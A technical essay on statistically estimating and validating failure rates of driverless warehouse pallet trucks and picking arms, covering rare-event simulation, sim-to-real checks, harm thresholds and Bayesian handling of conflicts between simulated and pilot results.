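The most direct method is to simulate crossings in the proportions in which they occur. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, define the remaining risk of a machine as an average over scenarios:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[f(x)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)$$

Here $x$ is a scenario, $p$ is the distribution of scenarios in service, and $f(x)$ is 1 if the machine behaves unsafely and 0 if it does not. For the pallet trucks, the engineers would first list what varies, such as walking speed, light, load and the distance at which a person appears. They would estimate from records how often each combination occurs, draw crossings at random using those frequencies, simulate them and count the failures. They need the frequencies of combinations because some conditions tend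 to occur together. If the night shift is both dim and crowded, drawing light and crowding separately will produce too few dim, crowded crossings.

Counting failures in randomly sampled simulated crossings gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate with a simple confidence interval, provided that the sampling distribution and the simulator are right, but it can take many runs. One failure in 5,000 hours is one in 20,000 crossings, so the operator would need to simulate about 2 million crossings to see 100 failures and estimate the rate to within about 20% either way. At five seconds of computing per crossing, that would take 116 days on one machine. He and colleagues call this problem the "curse of rarity" because most of the data contain almost no information about the events that matter.

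### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can avoid most of this computing. The engineers draw scenarios from a second distribution, $q$, in which difficult ones are more common, and then give each failure a weight that corrects for this:

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q$$

For the pallet trucks, one hard crossing in 200 hours is one in every 800 crossings. Suppose the operator simulates 1,000 hard crossings and 1,000 ordinary ones. Hard crossings make up half of the simulation but only 1/800 of real crossings, so each has a weight of 1/400. If all 40 failures are in hard crossings, the estimate is

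$$\frac{40 \times 1/400}{2{,}000} = \frac{1}{20{,}000} \text{ per crossing}$$

or one failure in 5,000 hours. Direct sampling would have taken about 800,000 crossings to produce as many failures.

The weights can also make the estimate unstable. An ordinary crossing has a weight of almost 2, about 800 times that of a hard one. If the policy had failed in just one of the 1,000 ordinary crossings, the estimate would have jumped to one failure in 240 hours. The engineers should therefore check how much of the result comes from the few failures with the largest weights. The method also cannot correct for situations missing from $q$. If $q$ contains no crouching people, the estimate leaves out every failure involving one, and the engineers cannot tell this from the output.

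The failure-rate estimate becomes less stable as engineers vary more conditions at once. Suppose ten independent conditions each occur in a tenth of real crossings, and the simulation makes each three times as common. A crossing with all ten conditions has a weight of 1/59,049, while a crossing with none has a weight of about 12. One failure with none of the conditions would then count as much as hundreds of thousands of failures with all ten.

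Importance sampling requires an accurate model of the real distribution of environments. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that researchers have used the method to evaluate a self-driving policy, but that the real distribution is hard to model and errors in the model can bias the resulting guarantees.

### Searching for a likely failure

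*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) describes adaptive stress testing as a search method that uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to find the most likely sequences of events that end in failure. A separate program controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as a person's steps or the noise in a camera image. It receives a reward when the machine fails and a penalty for each improbable disturbance, so over many runs it learns to cause failures with plausible disturbances.

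For the pallet trucks, the search might find that the policy fails when a person pauses behind a cart while low sunlight reaches the camera. If these conditions are independent, and a person pauses in one crossing in 20, a cart is in the way in one in 50, and low sunlight reaches the camera in one in 100, all three occur together once in 100,000 crossings. That is one failure every 25,000 hours, or 16 a year across the fleet.

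An estimate based on the failures that the search finds is a lower bound on the failure rate, because the policy may also fail in ways the search has not found. A search that finds no failures is not evidence of a particular rate, because the policy may be safe, or the search may have stopped too early or had no control over a disturbance that would cause a failure.

### Subset simulation and extreme values

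Subset simulation estimates a small probability by splitting it into larger ones. It needs a graded measure of how close each run came to failure. For the pallet trucks, this could be the distance between the truck and the person when the policy first commands a speed below 0.3 metres per second. The operator counts a distance below 2 metres as a failure.

The engineers run 1,000 crossings drawn from the real distribution and keep the worst 100. Suppose the distance was below 4.5 metres in all of these. They make small random changes to the 100 crossings to produce 1,000 new ones. They accept changes in a way that preserves the real proportions among crossings below 4.5 metres. They keep the worst 100 again and repeat. After four such steps, perhaps half of the fifth batch fall below 2 metres. The failure probability is the product of the shares:

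$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = \frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

The method needed about 5,000 runs instead of hundreds of thousands. But each batch is generated from a few crossings in the previous batch, so the runs are not independent, and a confidence interval calculated as if they were is too narrow. If all the crossings kept at an early step involve dim light, later batches may never include a separate danger, such as people carrying tall boxes.

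Extreme value methods use the same kind of measure but extrapolate from runs in which nothing failed. Engineers set a cutoff and fit a curve to the cases beyond it. The usual choice is the generalised Pareto distribution:

$$P(Y > y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

$Y$ is how far a case goes beyond the cutoff, $\sigma$ sets the scale, and $\xi$ sets how quickly the tail thins out. When $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$.

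Suppose that in 100 of 10,000 simulated crossings, the policy slows the truck with less than 3.5 metres left. A failure would be 1.5 metres beyond this cutoff. If $\sigma$ is 0.3 and $\xi$ is zero, the estimated rate is one failure in 3,700 hours. If $\xi$ is 0.2, the rate is one in 800 hours, which exceeds the limit. If $\xi$ is −0.2, the estimated rate is zero. With 100 cases, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.1, so we can hardly distinguish these three estimates from the data.

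Both methods assume that near failures lead gradually to failures. This is plausible when the policy brakes a little late. But if the policy mistakes a crouching worker for a carton, it does not slow down at all, and the other crossings may show no trend towards that error. Direct or importance sampling is therefore better for perception failures, with the confusing scenes included on purpose.

### What RoboGate's failure boundary measures

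Kim's RoboGate tests picking arms to map where failures begin. In its main campaign, Kim ran 30,000 simulated trials of a scripted pick-and-place controller, not a learned one. The first 20,000 were split equally between a Franka arm with a two-finger gripper and a UR5e arm with a suction gripper. These trials varied conditions such as friction, mass and the number of obstacles evenly over their ranges. Kim then concentrated another 10,000 trials on the conditions in which the Franka had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time.

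The Franka arm succeeded in 33.3% of the evenly spread trials and 63.9% of the concentrated ones. A scripted controller passed all 68 scenarios in a separate test suite. None of these results is a success rate for a warehouse, because the test conditions were not weighted by how often they would occur there.

The boundary itself is more useful. Kim fitted a formula for the friction at which the Franka succeeds half the time, given the object's mass *m* in kilograms:

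$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419m}{3.691 - 1.400m}$$

For a 0.1 kg object, the boundary is a friction coefficient of 0.43. Kim gives 0.62 for a 1 kg object, but the formula gives 0.82, so an operator should recalculate the values before using them to decide which goods to exclude.

A 50% boundary is also far from an acceptable failure rate, since a picking arm might have to fail on no more than 0.5% of picks. Solving the same fitted model for 99.5% success gives a friction of 1.9 for the 0.1 kg object, but Kim tested nothing above 1.2. The map therefore shows where picking becomes unreliable in the simulator without establishing how much friction an acceptable failure rate requires. Kim plans 500 real trials to check whether the boundary holds on a physical arm.

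Kim also tested seven learned models, which turn camera images and instructions into arm movements, on the 68 scenarios. Every model failed all 68, although only 10 are adversarial and 20 use ordinary objects, lighting and positions. The types of failure are less certain. For the model Octo-Small, Kim reports 8 collisions in one place and 14 in another, with missed grasps making up the rest. An operator would have to resolve this discrepancy before using the results to set a collision limit.

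The zero success rates should also be interpreted cautiously, because one of the models, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65% of trials in another simulator after Kim trained it further on that simulator's tasks. Kim attributes the gap to differences between the simulators, but the objects, workspaces and cameras also differed.

A fault in the connection between the models and the simulator could produce the same zero scores. Kim argues against this because the scripted controller passed every scenario. But that controller calculates arm positions directly, so it probably doesn't test the camera feed or the conversion of the models' commands. A better check would be to run a model in the simulator that already works on a real arm. If it also scores zero, the test is more likely to be at fault than the model.

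### Checking a simulator against real machines

Engineers can check a simulator by running the same policy from the same starting positions in simulation and on the real machine. Researchers often summarise the match with a Pearson correlation, which is 1 when simulated and real success rates lie on any rising straight line, so a simulator can have a high correlation and still give the wrong success rate.

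*DREAM* (2026) tested three types of policy in simulated copies of two real tasks. The simulations ranked the policies correctly, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real success in all but one case. This gap may not matter for choosing the best policy, but it does for judging whether a policy meets a threshold. For example, if a real arm succeeds in 95% of picks and the simulator gives 85%, the simulated failure rate is three times the real one.

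In *DREAM*, the error is on the cautious side. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), a learned simulator gave slightly higher scores than reality in comparisons using 20 starting positions for each of four tasks. Its scores also correlated strongly with real results, so a strong correlation doesn't show whether a simulator underestimates or overestimates failures.

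A simulator that matches real results on easy tasks may not match them on difficult ones. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for general handling tasks, which fell to 0.74 when the comparison included three precision tasks. When one of these tasks required placing glasses on a wooden shelf, the policy succeeded in 70% of real trials and none of the simulated ones. A simulator can also make a hard task too easy, which would be dangerous because it would understate the failure rate.

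Some simulators agree more closely with reality. In *WorldComposer* (2026), simulated and real success rates were nearly equal across three tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which builds scenes automatically from videos of real ones, had an average correlation of 0.911 across seven tasks and five types of policy.

A broader comparison is less encouraging. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing simulators with real robots, using five learned policies on nine tabletop tasks in 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.70, where 1 means two rankings are identical and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. When the researchers changed the lighting or blurred the images, the correlation between one simulator's ranking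 and the real one was exactly zero.

These rankings are uncertain because each real result comes from only five trials per policy, task and type of change. A policy that succeeds 80% of the time has a 33% chance of succeeding in all five trials. The study also raised the best simulator's rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875 by giving the policies extra training in that simulator. The extra training may help a developer compare policies, but an operator setting a failure limit needs results for the policy it will release.

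The same study suggests checking *which* conditions cause failures. On the real robots, unfamiliar objects caused the most failures, followed by changes in layout. Only one of the three simulators reproduced this order. If dim light causes most failures in staged tests of the pallet trucks, but people walking fast cause most failures in simulation, the two total failure rates could still match by chance. The match would disappear when the lighting or the traffic changed.

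*When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that, in a benchmark of learned simulators, visual quality was only a weak to moderate predictor of how useful the simulators were for robots.

### Correcting simulated results with real trials

A few paired trials can correct the results of many simulated ones. Badithela and colleagues use a method called prediction-powered inference. They take the average simulated result and add the average difference between the real and simulated results in the paired trials:

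$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

Here $N$ is the number of additional simulations, $n$ is the number of pairs, $Y$ is a real result and $f$ is a simulated one. If the simulator is too optimistic by the same amount everywhere, the second term removes the error.

One study tested a policy trained to pick up a tomato on many other objects. Each estimate used 60 objects tested on both a real and a simulated arm, plus up to 700 tested only in simulation. The real results alone gave a 90% confidence interval 0.187 wide, on a score from 0 to 1. Adding the simulations narrowed it to 0.16 and cut the number of real trials needed for that width by more than 25%.

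The gain from adding simulations depends on how well the simulator predicts individual real results. For the tomato policy, the correlation between paired simulated and real results was 0.72. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59, and adding simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by a little over 20%. When the researchers left out the second policy's hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and adding simulations no longer helped.

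The correction was necessary partly because the researchers had adjusted the simulator's lighting until the policy performed as well as possible. Without paired trials, an operator who did the same could make its trucks look safer than they are.

For the pallet trucks, the operator could restage 200 of its simulated hard crossings with a real truck and a dummy. If the policy fails in 14 of the real crossings but only 8 of the simulated ones, the simulated failure rate is too low by 6 in 200, or 3 percentage points. If the policy also fails in 4% of a large set of other simulations, adding the 3 points gives a corrected failure rate of 7%, or one failure in about 2,900 hours.

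If all 8 trials that failed in simulation are among the 14 that failed in reality, the 95% margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points. If only 5 are, the margin is 3.4 points, hardly better than the 3.5 points from the real trials alone. The operator hasn't run these trials yet, so its estimate of one failure in 5,000 hours is still uncorrected.

Paired trials, which compare real crossings with simulated ones, should stage hard crossings rather than typical ones. A policy that fails once in 20,000 typical crossings would almost certainly not fail in 200 of them, either in reality or in simulation. The real and simulated results would match in every pair, but 200 crossings without a failure would not rule out a real failure rate above 1%. Importance sampling and paired trials therefore work best together when both concentrate on the same difficult conditions, with a separate count of how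 often those conditions occur.

Operators may want to stop testing as soon as the result is clear, but an ordinary confidence interval is no longer valid if they check it repeatedly and stop when the result is favorable. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulated and real results in intervals that stay valid whenever testing stops. Its demonstrations use synthetic examples, so the method still needs trials on real robots.

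Credibility standards cover how a simulator is built and used, as well as how closely it matches real trials. The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are accurate, correctly built and fit for purpose. Under ASME V&V 40, a standard for medical devices, the required evidence depends on how much a decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. By that logic, the operator needs little evidence to use a simulator to find faults, but a great deal to use it in place of physical test hours. Betschinske and colleagues found no method that can fully replace field testing for road vehicles.

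### People, packages, floors and traffic

A simulation can miss how workers adapt to the trucks if its simulated people follow recorded paths regardless of what the truck does. Workers who learn that the trucks usually stop may start stepping out in front of them. If this raises the rate of hard crossings from one in 200 hours to one in 100, the failure rate doubles to one in 2,500 hours, even though the policy has not changed. Recordings of manual trucks cannot show this effect because people behaved differently around human drivers.

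He and colleagues suggest separating conditions that the machine does not influence, such as the weather, from those that it does. For the second kind, engineers can simulate the reasonable worst case, such as a person stepping out at the most dangerous moment a worker plausibly would. This gives a cautious bound on the failure rate rather than an expected rate. The bound can be far too strict if the simulated people behave in ways that real workers rarely do.

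Soft packages are difficult because they bend, sag and slip. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) compared simulated and real robots packing toys and routing ropes. In one toy-packing case, real and simulated success both peaked after 5,000 rounds of training and had fallen sharply by 7,000, so the simulator could help a developer choose which version to test. For some policies, though, the simulated and real success rates differed, and each real rate came from only 16 to 27 trials. An arm that succeeds in all 27 trials could still have a failure rate of about 10%. An operator that wants to limit failures with plastic mailing bags to 0.5% needs far more real picks, including picks of half-empty bags and bags that stick together.

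A reflective floor can affect the policy and the scanner together. On polished concrete, a camera image may include a person's reflection or lose a dark shoe in the glare, while a scanner's beam may bounce off the shiny surface and return a wrong distance. A simulator that gives the scanner perfect distances leaves out the cases in which the scanner and the policy both miss someone. The operator should record camera and scanner data on its own wet, worn and newly polished floors, and check that the simulator produces similar errors.

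Tests with a single truck miss the effects of traffic. Other trucks hide people from view, and a truck waiting at a junction can make an easy crossing hard. If passing trucks cause most of the hard crossings, doubling the number of trucks in the same aisles roughly doubles how often each truck meets a hard crossing. With twice as many trucks each failing about twice as often, total failures roughly quadruple.

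Congestion can also make needless stops spread. Suppose one truck stops for a shadow and blocks the three behind it, and each of those blocks another at the next junction. Seven trucks have now stopped, but a test with one truck would record only one stop. Workers may then squeeze between the stationary trucks, creating crossings that are missing from the stress set. The operator should therefore simulate the fleet at its highest permitted density and include workers who try to cut through the queue.

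## Reconciling records, experts and simulations when they disagree

The operator of the hypothetical fleet has two conflicts to resolve. The first is over the harm threshold. Its incident records led to a limit of one serious injury per million vehicle-hours, but management and the workers' representatives would accept at most 0.25 per million. This is a disagreement about values, so the operator needs a decision to settle it. The second is over how often the trucks fail to yield, and resolving it requires evidence, because the simulation predicts one failure in 5,000 hours while real trucks at a pilot site have failed nine times in 5,000 hours.

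A manager and an engineer can want different failure thresholds because they disagree about how much harm is acceptable or about how often a failure injures someone. If they accept the same harm threshold, they must disagree about how often a failure injures someone, and staged encounters with a dummy can help settle that.

### Choosing between two limits

Over ten years, the record-based limit allows the fleet four serious injuries and the agreed limit allows one. Before arguing about which is right, the operator should check that both count the same injuries. The record-based limit is based on injuries to pedestrians caused by manual trucks. If the representatives were also thinking of maintenance accidents and falling loads, their limit for failures to yield alone is lower than 0.25 per million.

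Betschinske and colleagues note that ISO 21448 permits principles beyond the ones it lists, so the standard does not rule out either limit. The midpoint would be 0.625 per million, but nobody has argued for that number or agreed to it. A middle value does not establish consensus either. For example, only half of the respondents would accept the crash rate for automated vehicles that He and colleagues cite.

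Taking the stricter limit is the simplest rule, because a fleet that meets 0.25 serious injuries per million hours also meets 1 per million. It also stops management from choosing whichever limit its trucks can meet. But the failure threshold would fall from one in 1,000 hours to one in 4,000, and the manual trucks would keep injuring people while the developers worked on the policy. At 2 serious injuries per million hours, manual trucks cause 0.8 a year over the fleet's 400,000 hours. Driverless trucks that just meet the looser limit cause 0.4, so each year of delay adds 0.4 injuries. Trucks that meet the stricter limit cause 0.1 a year, 0.3 fewer than the trucks the operator could have had earlier, so they would take 16 months to offset the injuries from a one-year delay and almost seven years to offset those from a five-year delay. This assumes that trucks released early would never improve.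 If the developers could improve them just as fast in service, the stricter limit would never offset the injuries from the delay.

The rule also becomes stricter with every group the operator consults. If five groups state limits that are equally likely to be above or below what workers would accept on reflection, the lowest has a 97% chance of being too strict. A single group that insists on a limit of zero could veto every machine.

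The operator can instead choose one limit and write down why the other does not apply. The best argument for 0.25 is that people at risk accepted it before anyone had seen results, whereas nobody agreed to the manual trucks' injury rate. To justify 1 per million, the operator would have to find a fault in the stricter limit itself, since the new trucks' inability to meet it is not a reason to reject it. For example, the representatives may have misunderstood what "at most one in ten years" means as an average, or they may prefer trucks that halve today's injuries to keeping today's trucks.

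Sometimes both limits can stand because they cover different injuries. The operator could allow one serious injury of any kind per million hours and 0.25 *permanent* injuries per million. Which of the two restricts the policy depends on how many serious injuries are permanent:

| Share of serious injuries that are permanent | Failure threshold from all serious injuries | Failure threshold from permanent injuries |
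|---|---|---|
| 10% | One in 1,000 hours | One in 400 hours |
| 25% | One in 1,000 hours | One in 1,000 hours |
| 50% | One in 1,000 hours | One in 2,000 hours |

The policy has to meet the stricter threshold in each row. Separate limits for severe and minor injuries are safer than one combined injury rate, because one can rise while the other falls, as happened at Amazon's robotic warehouses.

In the running example, the representatives say they would accept trucks that halve today's injury rate if the operator commits to reaching 0.25 per million later. The operator therefore keeps 1 per million as the limit for release, along with the failure threshold of one in 1,000 hours. It has to record this agreement before anyone sees the pilot results, or the looser limit will look like an excuse for those results.

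### Nine failures at the pilot site

The pilot used five trucks for three months, or 5,000 vehicle-hours in total. Nine failures in that time is one every 556 hours. If the simulated rate were right, the operator would expect one failure, and the probability of nine or more would be

$$P(X \ge 9) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{8} \frac{e^{-1}}{k!} \approx \frac{1}{900{,}000}$$

or about one in a million.

The pilot is much stronger evidence that the simulation is wrong than that the trucks exceed the failure threshold. Trucks exactly at the threshold, averaging one failure per 1,000 hours, would still have a 7% chance of nine or more failures in 5,000 hours. The operator can therefore be confident that something is wrong with its prediction, but not yet that the trucks exceed the threshold.

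The calculation also assumes that the failures were independent. If the nine came in three bursts, each caused by one worker in an unusual jacket, it would be fairer to count three events. An operator who expects one event has an 8% chance of seeing three or more, so the conflict would almost disappear. Checking the dates, places and people in the log takes an hour and should come before any statistics.

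### What pooling does to the conflict

The usual way to combine a predicted rate with a count is the gamma-Poisson update. It represents the prediction as a gamma distribution with two parameters, *a* and *b*, which act like *a* failures in *b* hours. After *k* real failures in *T* hours, the distribution changes as follows:

$$\lambda \sim \text{Gamma}(a,\, b) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \lambda \mid k, T \sim \text{Gamma}(a+k,\; b+T)$$

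The new mean is $(a+k)/(b+T)$, so the update adds the failures together and the hours together. If the operator counts the simulation as one failure in 5,000 hours, the pooled result is 10 failures in 10,000 hours, or one per 1,000 hours, which equals the failure threshold.

Neither source supports the pooled distribution. Its 95% interval runs from one failure in about 2,100 hours to one in about 590, which excludes both the simulated rate and the rate observed in the pilot. The 54% chance it gives that the trucks meet their limit comes from combining two sources that differ by a factor of nine, not from a close call between moderate views. At least one of the sources is wrong about this site.

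The formula also hides the conflict between the simulation and the pilot. The pooled distribution would be identical if the simulation had counted as five failures in 5,000 hours and the pilot had also seen five. *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (2016) shows the same effect for component lifetimes. Results are equally narrow whether the data agree with the earlier estimate or contradict it, which gives "a false sense of certainty" when they contradict it.

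The operator's choice of weight can determine whether the fleet passes. Counting the simulation as 5,000 hours was arbitrary. The simulation's estimate, based on 40 simulated failures and 20 hard crossings in the recordings, has about as much sampling error as 13 failures in 67,000 hours. Counting it as 67,000 hours gives a pooled rate of one failure in 3,300 hours, well within the limit. After nine failures in the pilot, any weight above 5,000 hours would let the fleet pass. Betschinske and colleagues note that ISO 21448 permits developers to reduce test driving by using experience from earlier vehicle programmes or expert knowledge of similar systems, but they found no standard method for turning such knowledge into a prior distribution, which represents what someone believes before seeing the data.

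The Space Shuttle's flight record showed which of two conflicting risk estimates was closer. After the Challenger accident in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. Under the managers' figure, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million, compared with 39% under the engineers' figure. A compromise would also have been too low, since the geometric mean of the two estimates, about 1 in 3,200, gives two or more losses a chance of only 1 in 1,100. Two losses are too few to confirm the engineers' figure precisely, and NASA modified the shuttle after the first one, but no reasonable allowance for this makes the managers' estimate plausible.

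### Testing for conflict before pooling

The one-in-a-million figure treats the simulated rate as exact. A fairer test averages over the prior distribution and asks how often it would produce a count at least as extreme as the real one. Penn (2026), in *bayprior*, describes software that runs this check for clinical trials, and attributes the method to the statistician George Box. For a prior that counts as one failure in *b* hours, the calculation is short:

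$$P(X \ge k) = \left(\frac{T}{b+T}\right)^{k} = \left(\frac{5{,}000}{10{,}000}\right)^{9} = \frac{1}{512}$$

The probability of this result is about 1 in 500. It falls to about 1 in 200,000 if the simulation counts as 13 failures in 67,000 hours. By default, Penn flags a conflict when the probability is below 5%, so the pilot conflicts with the simulation whichever weight the simulation is given.

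Penn's software reports five measures of conflict, including the overlap between the two distributions and the distance between their means. All five depend on the same gap between prior and data relative to their spreads, so warnings from all five are no stronger evidence of conflict than a warning from one. They also approximate both sources with normal curves, which is rough for small counts. For the pilot, the approximation gives a probability of about 1 in 90 instead of 1 in 512.

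A small pilot can easily miss a serious conflict. Suppose the operator had run the trucks for only 500 hours and seen one failure. The prior based on one failure in 5,000 hours gives a 9% chance of at least one failure in that time, so the check would not have flagged a conflict, even though the observed rate was ten times the simulated one. Penn cautions that such checks usually lack the statistical power for a yes-or-no decision. Finding no conflict in so few hours is very weak evidence that the pilot and the simulation agree.

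Once the check has found a conflict, continuing with the same prior is hard to defend. *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) allows this only when the analyst is absolutely convinced that the data will overwhelm the prior. Ten times as much pilot driving at the same failure rate would overwhelm it, giving a pooled result of 91 failures in 55,000 hours, or about one per 600 hours. With only 5,000 pilot hours, the prior still influences the result too much.

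Analysts who change the prior after seeing the data may be doing so to get the result they want, especially if their company has trucks to sell. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) describes a safeguard in which analysts list progressively weaker priors before they see any data, then move down the list until the conflict disappears. The operator's list might count the simulation first as 67,000 hours, then as 5,000, then as zero. The pilot conflicts with the first two entries, so the operator would have to estimate the rate from the pilot alone.

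A mixture of priors makes a similar change automatically. Suppose the operator gives 80% of the prior weight to the simulation, counted as 13 failures in 67,000 hours, and 20% to a vague alternative, counted as one failure in 1,000 hours. One failure in the pilot would have raised the simulation's share to 91%. Nine failures reduce it to 0.05%, and the estimated rate becomes one failure in about 600 hours.

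Another option is to use many priors and report the whole range of results. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (2016) applies this to components, and *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies it to robots. In a simple version for the pallet trucks, the operator keeps the simulated rate but varies its weight from 1,000 to 50,000 hours. If the pilot had produced one failure, every weight would give one failure in 5,000 hours. With nine failures, the results range from one in 2,900 to one in 650. This range includes the limit of one in 1,000, so the release decision depends on how far the operator trusts the simulation. A single pooled number would be more convenient, but it would hide that dependence.

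### Finding the cause

All of these methods limit the damage from a bad prior, but none explains why the simulation and the pilot disagree. The table lists six possible causes, roughly from easiest to hardest to check. The order matters because a mistake in an early row can look like simulator error, and the operator might spend months rebuilding a correct simulator. For the running example, the last column shows how many failures the simulation predicts for the pilot after each check.

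| Check | Evidence that settles it | Predicted failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failure definition | All pilot encounters, scored by the simulation's rule | 1 |
| Exposure | Working hours and crossings from the trucks' own logs | 1 |
| Controller version | Software and settings on the pilot trucks, compared with those in the simulation | 1 |
| Site conditions | Light, floor and load at each hard crossing | 1.9 |
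| Scenario frequency | Count of hard crossings in the pilot's recordings | 7.4 |
| Simulator error | Replays of the pilot failures and staged crossings with a dummy | 7.4 |

The simulation scores the policy's own commands, but pilot staff may have logged every stop triggered by the scanner as a failure. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) avoids this confusion by separately reporting the share of failures in which the robot's safety layer halted it. The operator has to rescore every encounter, because rescoring only the nine logged failures could lower the count but never raise it. For example, if the operator finds that the policy had already slowed down in two of the nine, but also finds two failures that nobody logged because the person jumped aside, the count stays at nine.

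**Exposure.** If the 5,000 hours included 1,000 hours of charging, the trucks failed nine times in 4,000 working hours and the conflict is larger. If three times as many people crossed the trucks' paths as in the simulation, correcting the simulation would raise its prediction from one failure to three. Heavier traffic would explain part of the conflict, but the trucks would still have to meet their hourly limit. In the example, the logs confirm 5,000 working hours and four crossings an hour.

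**Controller version.** Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can alter its behaviour enough to make earlier evidence unrepresentative. Settings matter as much as software. In *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation*, Verma, Cilio and colleagues (2026) automatically checked nine settings before comparing simulated runs. The check rejected six complete runs in which the camera was at the wrong height, an error that did not show in the scores. A similar check for the pallet trucks would compare camera positions, speed limits and software versions, which match in the example.

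**Site conditions and scenario frequency.** He et al. distinguish errors in a simulated machine from errors in its simulated surroundings, and either can make the simulation understate the risk. The pallet truck simulation assumed that a tenth of hard crossings happen in dim light, where the policy fails in 35% of them, compared with 5 of 900 in better light. At the pilot site, a fifth of hard crossings are dim, which raises the expected failure rate from 4% to 7.4%. The simulation also assumed one hard crossing in 200 hours, or 25 during the pilot, but the recordings contain 100 because workers have learned that the trucks usually stop and step out more often. With 100 hard crossings and a 7.4% failure rate, the simulation predicts 7.4 failures, so the nine observed are no longer surprising.

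The explanation also has to fit the individual failures. If it is right, about seven of the 7.4 predicted failures should happen in dim light, and the chance of four or more of the nine actual failures happening in good light is roughly 1 in 900. If that many had happened in good light, the operator would have to look for another explanation.

Scenario frequency can also explain the opposite conflict, when stress tests find many failures and the pilot finds none. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation on average. A stress test can expose many such faults, so a long list of them doesn't show that the machine will often fail at work. The operator should still fix those that could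 kill someone.

**Simulator error.** In the example, little of the disagreement is left for simulator error to explain. But the pilot's nine failures are compatible with an expected count between about 4 and 17, so the simulator could still understate failures by half without anyone noticing. Replaying the failures would show whether the simulated truck makes the same mistakes. That takes work, and 37% of participants in *Bridging Research and Practice* rated the effort of converting a real problem into a simulation as high. Participants also found that the simulated failures matched those they had seen on real robots, though one would still retest in the real world. Retesting is sensible because a simulator can reproduce the right kinds of failure and still get their frequency wrong.

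The way engineers build a simulated scene can greatly affect how closely its scores match real ones. Verma and colleagues built two simulated copies of the same robot workstation, ran two policies on five tasks in each, and compared the scores with 200 real trials. In the first copy, they measured the objects' size and gave each object its own mass and friction. In the second, they judged size by eye and used the software's default physics, and the collision shapes filled in the hollows of bowls and mugs. The average error was 7.0 percentage points in the first copy and 17.5 in the second. Verma and colleagues work for Kaedim, which makes the more accurate method and paid for the real trials, although an outside evaluator ran and graded them. Because the copies differed in their objects, physics and background scenes, the result does not show which difference mattered most.

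Finding the cause also shows the operator what to fix. With the pilot's traffic but no dim crossings, the simulation predicts 0.56 failures in 5,000 hours, or about one every 9,000 hours. Better lamps could therefore bring the site within the limit without a change to the policy. That estimate rests on only five simulated failures in good light, so the operator would need to repeat the pilot after installing the lamps.

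### When agreement means little

Suppose the pilot had not yet started, and the simulation, the expert panel, and a replay of the manual trucks' recordings through the new policy all gave an estimate of one failure in 5,000 hours. This agreement would be less reassuring than it looks, because all three estimates depend on the same 20 hard crossings. The simulation took its rate of hard crossings from the recordings, and the experts had read a report based on them. If people behaved differently around driverless trucks, the estimates would all be wrong in the same way.

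Pooling makes this mistake more serious. If the operator counts each source as one failure in 5,000 hours and then adds the pilot's nine failures, the total is 12 failures in 20,000 hours, or about one every 1,700 hours. The calculated chance that the trucks meet their limit rises from 54% to 98%, although the two extra sources add almost no information.

If *n* sources are equally precise and the correlation between the errors of any two is $\rho$, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many independent sources:

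$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$, three sources provide as much information as 1.15 independent ones, and a thousand would provide only as much as 1.25. Nobody can measure $\rho$ reliably from a single project, so the formula is more useful as a warning against counting correlated sources as independent than as a way to calculate a correction.

The operator can trace each estimate back to its recordings, reports, people and software, then change one shared input and see which estimates change. If hard crossings happen once in 50 hours instead of once in 200, the simulated failure rate rises to one in 1,250 hours. If the experts and the replay analysts would raise their estimates by the same factor, the operator should count the three as one source for that question. Two simulators can also share errors. Verma and colleagues used the same robot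 model, controller and starting positions in both copies of their simulator, so agreement between the copies would not have exposed a mistake in any of these.

Experts are a particular problem because good practice requires the facilitator to show them the full injury record, after which they cannot serve as an independent check on it. They can still contribute what the record leaves out. For example, an order picker may know that people cut through a gap in the racks at the end of a shift, which does not appear in any accident report because nobody has been hit there yet.

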